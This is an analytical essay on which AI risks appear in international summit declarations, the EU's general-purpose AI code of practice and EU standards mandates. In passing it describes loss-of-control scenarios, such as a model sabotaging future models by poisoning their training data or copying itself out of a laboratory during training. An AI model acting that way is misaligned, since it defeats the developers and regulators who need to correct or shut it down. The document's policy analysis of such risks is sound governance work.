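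Several harms still appear in the New Delhi text, but as aims. The drafters encouraged countries to cooperate on "skilling and reskilling", where an earlier drafter might have written about job loss. As with Bacchi's example of training for women, the remedy implies that the problem is what workers lack. Energy is the exception, because the drafters acknowledged AI's growing demands on power, infrastructure and natural resources. However, they proposed more efficient systems and did not suggest using fewer.

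### Why the United States signed this one

American officials still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States then signed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" made this possible by letting the United States cooperate without accepting any rule or new institution.

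A comparison with the Paris text supports this explanation and adds to it. The New Delhi draft drops the words that reportedly annoyed the Americans in 2025. It does not contain "inclusive", "sustainable" or "diversity", and it does not mention the United Nations. It includes "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". In six places, governments only "take note" of an initiative.

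This is much closer to what the unanimity model predicts. India wanted as many signatories as possible, and its government said it had delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more. AFP counted 86 countries that signed. An organiser with that goal has good reason to cut whatever a reluctant government dislikes. Without an earlier draft, though, nobody can tell whether the Americans demanded the wording or the Indians anticipated their objections. If the Indians anticipated them, no objection would have been written down, much as the Springdale administrators never voiced their grievances.

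Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American signature as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Russell was milder this time and thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential" if countries went on to build binding ones. Kak's inference goes a little too far, since an administration can sign a harmless text simply because it gives up nothing by signing, though that is a weak defence of the text.

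### The case for access

India's case for its agenda is stronger than the declaration. Most countries do not build frontier models and have no prospect of doing so. Brookings describes a widespread fear among them that high costs, regulatory barriers or systems unsuited to their needs will shut them out. India has 22 official languages, so it has a particular interest in models that work in more than English. When a health ministry with too few doctors cannot get a useful diagnostic tool, patients are also harmed, probably sooner than they would be by a loss of control over AI.

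The organisers also opened the New Delhi summit to the public, unlike the one at Bletchley, and about 300,000 people attended. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Some sessions still covered safety. Bengio presented the second scientific report, and other sessions dealt with how to test models that are too capable for existing tests to measure.

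The argument for access explains why a host would add development to the agenda, but not why severe risks had to come off it. An engineered pathogen would reach countries with no AI industry, and they would have fewer hospitals to cope with it. Aguirre and Tegmark's proposal would have served both purposes, because a country that helps test dangerous models also gains skills it can use elsewhere. The two subjects do compete for ministers' time and, apparently, for American approval.

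### The Paris Call

France then produced a very different text. On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of advanced models. That evening the Élysée published a declaration on frontier models in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control".

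These repeat Bletchley's two priorities in more detail. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies commit to sharing warnings, and see value in reporting serious "AI control incidents". The network of testing institutes, which the drafters of the 2025 statement had cut, is back under a new name without the word "safety". The text omits discrimination, job loss and concentrated power, and does not refer them to another forum.

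The Canadian and Dutch copies differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the list is still changing. The Dutch page, published the following day, lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The text differs in one place. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy leaves out verification. Governments might have disagreed over the word, since it means checking that others are doing what they promised, or a press office may have pasted in an earlier draft by mistake.

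In 2025 the UK refused to sign a French text, saying that it neglected national security. In 2026 it signed a French text that concentrated on security, even though the United States still had not signed. This makes the British explanation for the 2025 refusal look more sincere than it did at the time.

The United States, China, Google and Meta are absent from all these lists, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. A smaller group of willing governments could name risks that 86 governments could not, as expected under the theory of consensus editing. But group size alone doesn't explain this well, because 28 countries, including the United States and China, had named the same risks in 2023. The least willing governments had since changed their positions.

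The Call also complicates Baumgartner and Jones's theory that the list of risks changes when the subject moves to a new institution. France hosted both meetings under the same president, 21 months apart, but its list of risks was almost reversed. The kind of meeting, the guests and the technology had changed, and Macron now said that advanced AI posed real risks to collective security.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because the signatories promise to support independent evaluation of models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate". These qualifications are unsurprising, since companies signed the text alongside governments, and the firms that would carry the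 duties therefore had a say in accepting the wording. The thresholds that governments promised in Seoul are still missing two and a half years later.

### Geneva 2027

The next full summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and its organisers are still deciding what it will cover. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that each earlier summit reflected the character of its host, and recommends a "practical, balanced, and human-centred" agenda for Geneva. The Swiss started by asking what suited Switzerland. In February 2026, as the Indian summit was closing, Ambassador Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, gave a statement welcoming its focus (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Six weeks later he co-moderated a round table in Zürich on what the Geneva summit should do.

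GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines that discussion with written replies to an online call, which drew 55 submissions, 52 of which answered the guiding questions. In the first question, Schneider proposed building the summit on Switzerland's strengths and looking for issues the country was better placed than others to handle. Schneider also asked where there was already broad agreement and, in a third question, advised thinking about likely opponents and the chances of success.

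These are sensible questions for planning a successful event, but they work against a risk like loss of control, which has no special connection with Switzerland, divides governments and has powerful opponents. Participants were free to raise that risk, but the summary of their views does not mention it. The summary recommends five priorities: trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian concerns, and help for smaller states. Some submissions raised economic concentration and the dominance of a few platforms. Some participants wanted the summit to move beyond "risk rhetoric" towards resilience and best practice.

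GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace warn that their summary is not a representative survey. It collects recurring themes, so it could easily have omitted a single submission on loss of control. The choice of whom to invite probably also affected the summary. The 42 people at the round table included staff from Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Swisscom, as well as many university researchers. Judging by their listed affiliations, nobody came from a trade union or an organisation devoted mainly to AI safety.

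The opposite happened with military AI. It was a prominent part of one of the two groups of issues that stood out in the replies, because Geneva is the centre of humanitarian law. The consultation also produced a recommendation that Switzerland consider a workstream on high-risk uses, including military ones. But the Swiss Federal Council did not mention military AI in the two priorities it announced in August, which were prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". If the Swiss follow the Paris footnote, they will leave military AI out altogether.

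The word "safe" can include loss of control, but "use" narrows the scope. A model could copy itself out of a laboratory during training, before any customer has used it. The Paris Call's drafters addressed this by naming training and internal use. The Swiss could do the same, since the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes its framework as "sufficiently open" to respond to developments in the field. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit and will help decide its practical focus. The Federal Council has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda.

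Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications held an online workshop about the next summit with civil society organisations in May. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that the more than 65 participants asked the Swiss to base the summit on human rights. They also wanted it to treat biometric surveillance, data taken without consent, and the water and energy costs of data centres as risks, in addition to longer-term frontier risks. They complained that frontier risks had dominated many governance processes, which was fair about Bletchley but no longer fair about the last two summit declarations. They asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how the organisers used their contributions.

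Extreme risks also have advocates in Geneva. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) announced a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The proposal covers four categories of risk: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human control. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, spoke at the launch on 6 July. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), he described a common concern that AI was developing much faster than governments' ability to regulate it. According to ICT4Peace, the heads of the Red Cross federation and other international organisations attended.

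ICT4Peace had also helped to run the consultation whose summary left out loss of control. The organisation clearly thought the subject mattered. It published that summary after asking people about Swiss strengths and useful tools, and its other list after a project that had set out to study the most severe risks.

On the same July day, at the UN's first Global Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty countries and named the threats that governments should recognise. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) lists them as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. Loss of control is not on the list, though it could still be added. Rösti also said that Switzerland would press in 2027 for everyone, including developing countries, to have a part in AI.

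The Swiss also told the May workshop that they did not want to duplicate the UN Dialogue. British officials used much the same argument in 2023 to leave bias and automation to other forums, and the Swiss could use it to leave severe risks to the UN. But the Dialogue's next session, a month before the Geneva summit, may be its last.

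## How the EU code for general-purpose AI made some risks optional

Unlike a summit declaration, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. It requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The legislators defined that term broadly and left the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks. They must also consider a much longer list, including discrimination and concentration of power, but they can drop any risk on it that they conclude is not systemic.

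### The definition in the Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. British officials had used nearly the same definition of frontier AI for Bletchley.

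Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties. The law presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The European Commission can also designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

The legislators gave examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. The examples include "unintended issues of control", a phrase repeated from the Bletchley Declaration, as well as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, loss of privacy, and harmful bias and discrimination. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties. Whether a lawyer expects a list of systemic risks to include discrimination may depend on whether they start from these examples or from the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition.

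The code is voluntary. Developers can sign and follow it to show regulators that they are meeting their legal duties, but in the final text on safety and security, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers who don't sign have the same duties and must show in another way that they meet them. The drafters therefore could not remove a risk from the Act. But CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, pointed out in its comments on the first draft that developers would prioritize the risks the code singled out.

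### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops.

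The first draft of the code came out in November 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, it listed these systemic risks: cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

Participants could then propose additions in a survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They had 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, for each answer about the list of risks, but 2,000 characters for each answer about copyright. They could also attach longer documents, so the limit probably did little harm to organisations with staff to write them.

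The table shows the status of the main risks in all four versions. Signatories had to treat risks on the "main list" as systemic, but only had to consider whether those on the "second list" were. In the first column, "not listed" means the risk was not one of the original six.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
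| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list, as "loss of control" | Main list, as "loss of control" |
| AI that automates AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
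| Manipulation | Main list | Main list, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Main list, as "harmful manipulation" | Main list, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Discrimination | Main list | Main list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Second list | Second list |
| Privacy violations | Not listed | Second list | Second list | Second list |
| Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults | Not listed | Second list | Second list | Second list |
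| Environmental harm | Not listed | Second list | Second list | Second list |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Second list |

The main list shrank from six risks to four because the drafters took discrimination off it and merged the automation of AI research into loss of control, where it remains. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the range of risks in scope had narrowed since the first draft. The main list did narrow, but by the end the drafters had also named many risks outside the original six. Concentration of power first appears in the final version, as one example among many.

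The optional second list was already in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the chairs published on 19 December 2024. The section, called "Additional risks for consideration", covered privacy, surveillance, sexual abuse images, accidents and infrastructure failures, and ended with a catch-all for other large-scale harms. Commentators disagree about when the list appeared. Most of the protests came after the third draft, in March 2025, and treated it as new.

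CDT Europe had complained that the first draft addressed neither privacy nor abuse images, so the second list was an improvement for those risks. Discrimination moved up from last place to fourth on the main list in December, ahead of loss of control, but three months later it was on the second list.

The March version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also weakened the second list. Under the December draft, signatories would "commit to considering" the risks on it. The March draft listed them "for potential consideration", and a developer had to consider them only if it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

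The third draft also gave the two lists different consequences. For each risk on the main list, developers had to define measurable levels and treat at least one as unacceptable. The drafters' example for loss of control was a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data. The drafters made these levels optional for all other risks after stakeholders objected that the levels might not suit those risks. A developer therefore had to decide in advance how much loss of control was unacceptable, but not how much discrimination was.

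The code also narrowed one category while hardly changing its name. CDT Europe's comments show that the first draft covered a loss of trust in the media caused by large-scale disinformation or misinformation. The final text defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". A model that accidentally invents a false medical claim and repeats it to millions of people doesn't fit that definition. Accidental misinformation therefore lost its fixed place, although false content is still an example on the second list.

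### How a developer identifies a risk

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues replaced the March draft's weak language with a procedure. Developers must first list the four fixed risks. They must then list other risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and concentration of power. They must also consider past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office.

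Next, the developer decides whether each candidate risk is systemic. Following the definition in the Act, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Other characteristics, such as harm that is fast or difficult to reverse, count in favour but are not required. If the developer concludes that a risk is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again. None of these steps applies to a risk that the developer concludes is not systemic.

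Suppose a company releases a leading model, and other firms build it into hundreds of recruitment products that summarise job applications. The model produces poorer summaries when applicants write in a regional dialect. Discrimination is one of the examples in the code, so the company has to list it as a candidate risk. Two of the essential characteristics are easy to show. Unfair summaries of millions of applications could have a significant impact on the market, and the fault would spread to every product that uses the model.

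Discrimination may lack the other characteristic, which is that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If the company tests a three-year-old model and finds the same prejudice, it can argue that the risk is not specific to those capabilities and drop discrimination at this stage. Oddly, this means that the more common a fault is among AI models, the easier it is for the developer of the best one to set it aside.

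The company would have a weaker argument if the prejudice grew as models improved. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research suggesting that larger models can be more prejudiced than smaller ones against people who use African-American English, even though they understand it better. With evidence like this, discrimination could pass all three tests. The developer first judges whether it does, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement.

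Developers cannot use the argument about older models for the four fixed risks, because the drafters have already decided that those risks are systemic. A company has to assess harmful manipulation in its newest chatbot even though fraudsters also manipulate people with old ones. The company must decide for itself whether any other risk is systemic, and it has more work to do if it decides that one is.

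The final version was still an improvement on the third draft. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission from 16 organisations and individuals, including Avaaz and the Ada Lovelace Institute, had objected that the drafters were replacing the investigation of risks with an optional selection. The final version requires an investigation again, but still contains the condition that allows a company to end it early.

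### Whether the Act required the narrower list

The strongest protest came from politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Parliament's lead negotiator and the representative of the Spanish presidency of the Council. In March 2025 they told the Commission that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether it is covered, but the developer of any covered model must assess every kind of harm in the definition.

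The wording of Article 3(65) does not fully support the negotiators. It attaches the phrase about high-impact capabilities to the risk itself, and a drafter who ignored that phrase would also have been rewriting the law, but in the other direction. The negotiators have a better case on discrimination. They had named it in Recital 110 as an example of systemic risk, so they evidently believed it could meet the definition. They had also allowed the Commission to designate models based on their impact, which would make little sense if only new capabilities mattered.

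The drafting record further weakens the experts' position. In the second draft, their first consideration for choosing the main risks was that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, and they included discrimination on the main list. In March they took discrimination off the list, which they said they had "sharpened" to focus on risks specific to those capabilities. They had applied the same criterion twice in three months and reached opposite results. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as legal advice or better arguments from participants, but their published explanation does not give them.

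Another defence of the third draft was that risks to fundamental rights arise when someone builds a model into a product, so the company that makes the product should deal with them. Civil society groups report this argument in their letter without naming who made it. The argument has some force because a model's developer may not know that a customer will use it to rank job applicants, or which groups the customer's software will treat unfairly.

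However, the second draft also required that model developers be able to assess a risk meaningfully, and discrimination had passed that test too. Its drafters described the risk as arising from "model propensities", a model's own tendencies. Before anyone has built a product with a model, researchers can measure some kinds of prejudice by giving it two versions of the same text that differ only in dialect. The civil society groups added that the Act gives duties to both model developers and product-makers, so a product-maker's duty to check for bias does not cancel the developer's.

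Kingdon's theory is that issues advance when officials have a workable remedy for them, which would predict that testable risks get onto the list. The second draft's criteria fit this well, since they favoured risks that companies or scientists had already shown they could assess. But the theory does not explain why the drafters removed discrimination from the list, because tests for bias were at least as well established as tests for loss of control.

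Company practice probably explains more. The civil society letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on frameworks many companies already used. According to the letter, only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited dealt seriously with human rights and child abuse images, and those of Meta and Google left out bias. A list based on these documents would favour weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The groups also suspected that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the code so that more companies would sign it. The drafts show that companies had separate workshops with the chairs, but not who asked for discrimination to be removed.

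### The argument that other laws cover the rest

The drafters did care about discrimination. In the third draft, they stressed that some of the risks they had left off the main list were serious, but argued that other laws would deal with them better. They pointed to the AI Act's rules for products built on models, the EU's data protection law, and its laws on online platforms and digital markets. Their argument is stronger than the similar one British officials made before Bletchley because it relies on binding laws.

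CDT found gaps in each of the laws it reviewed. The AI Act's rules on high-risk products apply only to listed uses, so a product outside the list can contain a biased model without triggering them. The maker of a high-risk product must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. It may be unable to do either if the fault lies in a model it bought from another company. The code didn't require model developers to tell product makers what they had done to detect bias in the training data.

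Data protection law covers a model only if it contains personal data, which regulators have to judge case by case. The platform law requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model's developer might not run one. The digital markets law applies to a short list of very large companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

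The third draft names risk to the environment on its second list, so CDT overstated one point when it wrote that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether. Its main argument still holds, because the other laws cover many cases of discrimination by AI products but few require the developer of the underlying model to look for discrimination.

CDT and the civil society groups also accused the drafters of departing from an international consensus. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, included bias and privacy among the established harms from general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired both that report and one of the code's working groups, which made the difference look awkward. The argument is much weaker now because the report's 2026 edition dropped both subjects.

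### Whether loss of control deserved a fixed place

CDT Europe objected instead to the risks at the top of the list. In its comments on the first draft, it called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and doubted there was clear evidence of severe risk. It also questioned whether current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological weapons or cyberattacks that existing technology already posed. Developers have limited staff and money, and CDT Europe feared that work on speculative risks would leave less of both for addressing bias, which researchers had already measured. It wanted the drafters either to rank risks by the strength of the evidence or to make clear that the order meant nothing.

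This criticism was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues gives all three risks a firmer basis. However, the evidence for loss of control still comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

The drafters also improved the definition. In December 2024 they described the risk as "issues related to the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", and gave examples but no clear test. The final definition is based on whether humans can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which an evaluator can at least try to measure.

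Even in 2024, the point about evidence was a better reason to keep discrimination than to remove loss of control. A developer that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford to test it for five kinds of risk. Smaller developers have a better case for a short list, but the drafters had already planned simpler procedures for them. There is also a good reason for the text to require developers to consider loss of control. A company has little commercial interest in concluding that its own model might escape correction, so a rule that let it decide whether the risk counted would be weakest where the harm could be irreversible.

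Concentration of power raises a similar conflict of interest, but the code does not automatically treat it as a systemic risk. A developer that follows the code has to consider whether its model could concentrate power, quite possibly in the developer's own hands, and then judge whether this risk is specific to the model's advanced capabilities. A dominant company could argue that its power comes from its customers, data centres and capital instead. Competition authorities may be better judges of that than the company, but they do not normally study political power.

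### Four fixed risks and thirteen academic categories

Academics have listed many more than four systemic risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, draws on 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents. It sorts the risks in those papers into 13 categories and identifies 50 sources that could contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, discrimination, environmental harm, failures of governance and concentration of power.

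Loss of control is the only one of these five that the code requires every signatory to assess. Most of the difference comes from the definition. Uuk and colleagues took the Act's concept to mean large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and they did not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. Discrimination and environmental harm easily qualify under this reading. The code's second list is fairly close to the academic one, and its examples range from democratic processes to animal welfare.

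A literature review also has a different purpose from a code. It records what researchers have written about, and can include a category without showing that the danger is likely or that a company could do anything about it. If the drafters had made all 13 categories compulsory, developers would have had to test for failures of governance, and it is hard to see what such a test would measure. The comparison is a reason to lengthen the main list, particularly where good tests exist, but not to copy the whole taxonomy into the code.

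### The code in force

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, a year after their duties began, so as of December 2026 any enforcement has had very little time to affect which risks companies choose. Outsiders will also find any effect hard to measure. Developers must report their assessments to the AI Office, but since the third draft the code has asked them to publish this material only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could have ruled out discrimination without the public seeing its reasons.

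When the code came out, its chairs asked the Commission for changes that could narrow the duties further. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 developers. The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover far more, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. The chairs suggested, among other things, that the Commission declare it would apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That would spare developers of ordinary models a lot of pointless work, but it would also make it easier for developers of leading models to leave discrimination off their list of risks.

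The chairs also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first full review would come in mid-2027. The Commission could then move discrimination back to the main list, or publish the kind of evidence that would show when bias counts as specific to advanced models.

The drafters' case for moving discrimination to the optional risks relied partly on the EU's duties for high-risk uses, so the EU weakened that case when it postponed those duties. In the recruitment example, the model's developer can rule out discrimination as a systemic risk, and the companies that sell the products do not yet have to meet the high-risk rules meant to address it. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can still turn to ordinary equality and data protection law, but would first have to find out that a model's bias had affected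 the result.

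## How mandates limit standards bodies and testing institutes

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply with them were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. For example, the Act requires a company that sells recruitment software to make it accurate, and a standard should specify how to measure that accuracy. Standards committees have a lot of freedom over such details but little over which risks they address, because their mandates usually determine those. Government institutes that test advanced AI models also have mandates, and in 2025 ministers in London and Washington rewrote those of their institutes.

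### From request to ballot

A standard can start with a proposal from a national standards body or, in the EU, a request from the European Commission. Since 1985 EU legislators have put only "essential requirements" into many product laws and left the technical details to private standards organisations. Two of these, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.

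The committee divides a request into projects, each with a title and a scope clause that briefly states what the standard will cover. A working group writes a draft. National bodies then collect public comments and vote on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry. They normally vote again on the revised text before publication. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists six steps for the whole process.

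The Commission then checks the standard against the request and the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law.

Widening the scope becomes harder once a draft exists. The working group needs new definitions, probably new experts, and approval from national bodies that may have supported the project because it was narrow. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that disputes over new projects and their scope strained the committee's decision-making and caused delays. CEN and CENELEC can suggest a change to the scope of the request itself, but the Commission decides whether to make it.

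In September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering proposals that did not directly serve the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The boards accepted that some of these proposals met a real market need, but postponed them until the requested standards had been through enquiry.

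### The Commission's ten deliverables

The European Commission made its first standardisation request in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harm must be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must arise from the design and development of a high-risk system, given the system's intended purpose.

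If a bank's credit-scoring software turns down applicants because of the ethnic make-up of their district, it threatens a fundamental right, and several of the ten standards should help the software's supplier find the fault. If a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot to write to the bank's customers, none of the standards applies, because no high-risk system is involved. Only the standards on human oversight and robustness address loss of control, for example if a bank employee cannot override the software. Concentration of power is not among the ten areas, although the Commission listed democracy among the rights that the standards should help to protect.

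The request also leaves out the duties that the Act places on developers of general-purpose models, largely because of timing. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) concentrated on high-risk systems because the proposed law did. The Commission issued the final request in May 2023, about three weeks before Parliament voted to put duties on the models themselves. By the time the Commission rewrote the request in 2025, the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, but the Commission deliberately kept the 2023 scope.

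Article 40 of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", which left it free not to request standards for those models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. By October 2026 the Commission had made no request for general-purpose model standards. A developer that follows the code therefore gets no presumption of conformity, while the supplier of a high-risk product built on the same model may eventually get one.

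The Commission seems not to have followed a firmer instruction in the same article of the Act, which says its request "shall also ask" for work on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems consume. None of the ten deliverables is about energy, and the Commission did not explain why. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI that the committee has published. But guidance alone cannot give a supplier the presumption of conformity, so suppliers have no legal incentive to follow the report.

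### Two missed deadlines and a changed scope

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the second, only ten weeks after the new request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 they decided to let a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. They would also skip the second vote if the first was positive. These changes were a sensible way to save time, but they made it even less likely that a newcomer would add another risk to the list.

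In January 2026 the national bodies rejected the draft standard on quality management and sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version in July, and the Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and was still the only one a week later.

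The risk management standard matters more for which risks companies consider, and its scope changed during drafting. In February 2026 ETUC described a draft covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". A revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope clause in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft sent out for enquiry in May, covers only health, safety and fundamental rights and doesn't mention markets or society. Damage to the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

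The word "markets" was the closest the standard came to concentration of power. Removing it may have changed little, since the Commission's request had never covered markets and the committee may just have been tidying up the text. ETUC also only summarised the earlier scope clause, so the actual wording might have been different. The German standards body, DIN (2026), reports that the enquiry on the new draft ran in Germany until 11 November 2026, so the draft could be revised again.

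Outsiders can't easily find out who wanted the change, because the committee's projects are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and disclose the experts' employers. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It told the Ombudsman that it could not interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard met the legal requirements.

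The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. So the public can read the Commission's decision to limit the subject, but not the arguments about what to do within those limits.

### A company's risk and the public's

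The international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published AI standards before the Act was passed. European committees often adopt such standards, which saves years of work. The Commission was willing to use them, but only if they were compatible with the Act, and the main obstacle was their definition of risk.

ISO/IEC (2023) wrote the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 to help an organisation handle AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations to others. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023), gives organisations guidance on managing AI risks. It goes with ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an explanation by the American standards body ANSI, describes how users identify risks by looking at their AI-related objectives and at possible sources of risk.

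Suppose a lender's software wrongly turns down 1,000 good applicants a year. Each applicant loses €2,000 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, and the lender loses €50 of profit on each. Fixing the software would cost €200,000 a year.

Loss to the lender: 1,000 × €50 = €50,000

Loss to the applicants: 1,000 × €2,000 = €2,000,000

If the lender's only objective is profit, it will not repair the software, because the repair costs four times as much as the fault costs the lender, even though the repair's value to the public is ten times its price. Concentration of power is an even starker case, because a company that comes to dominate its market has probably achieved its objectives.

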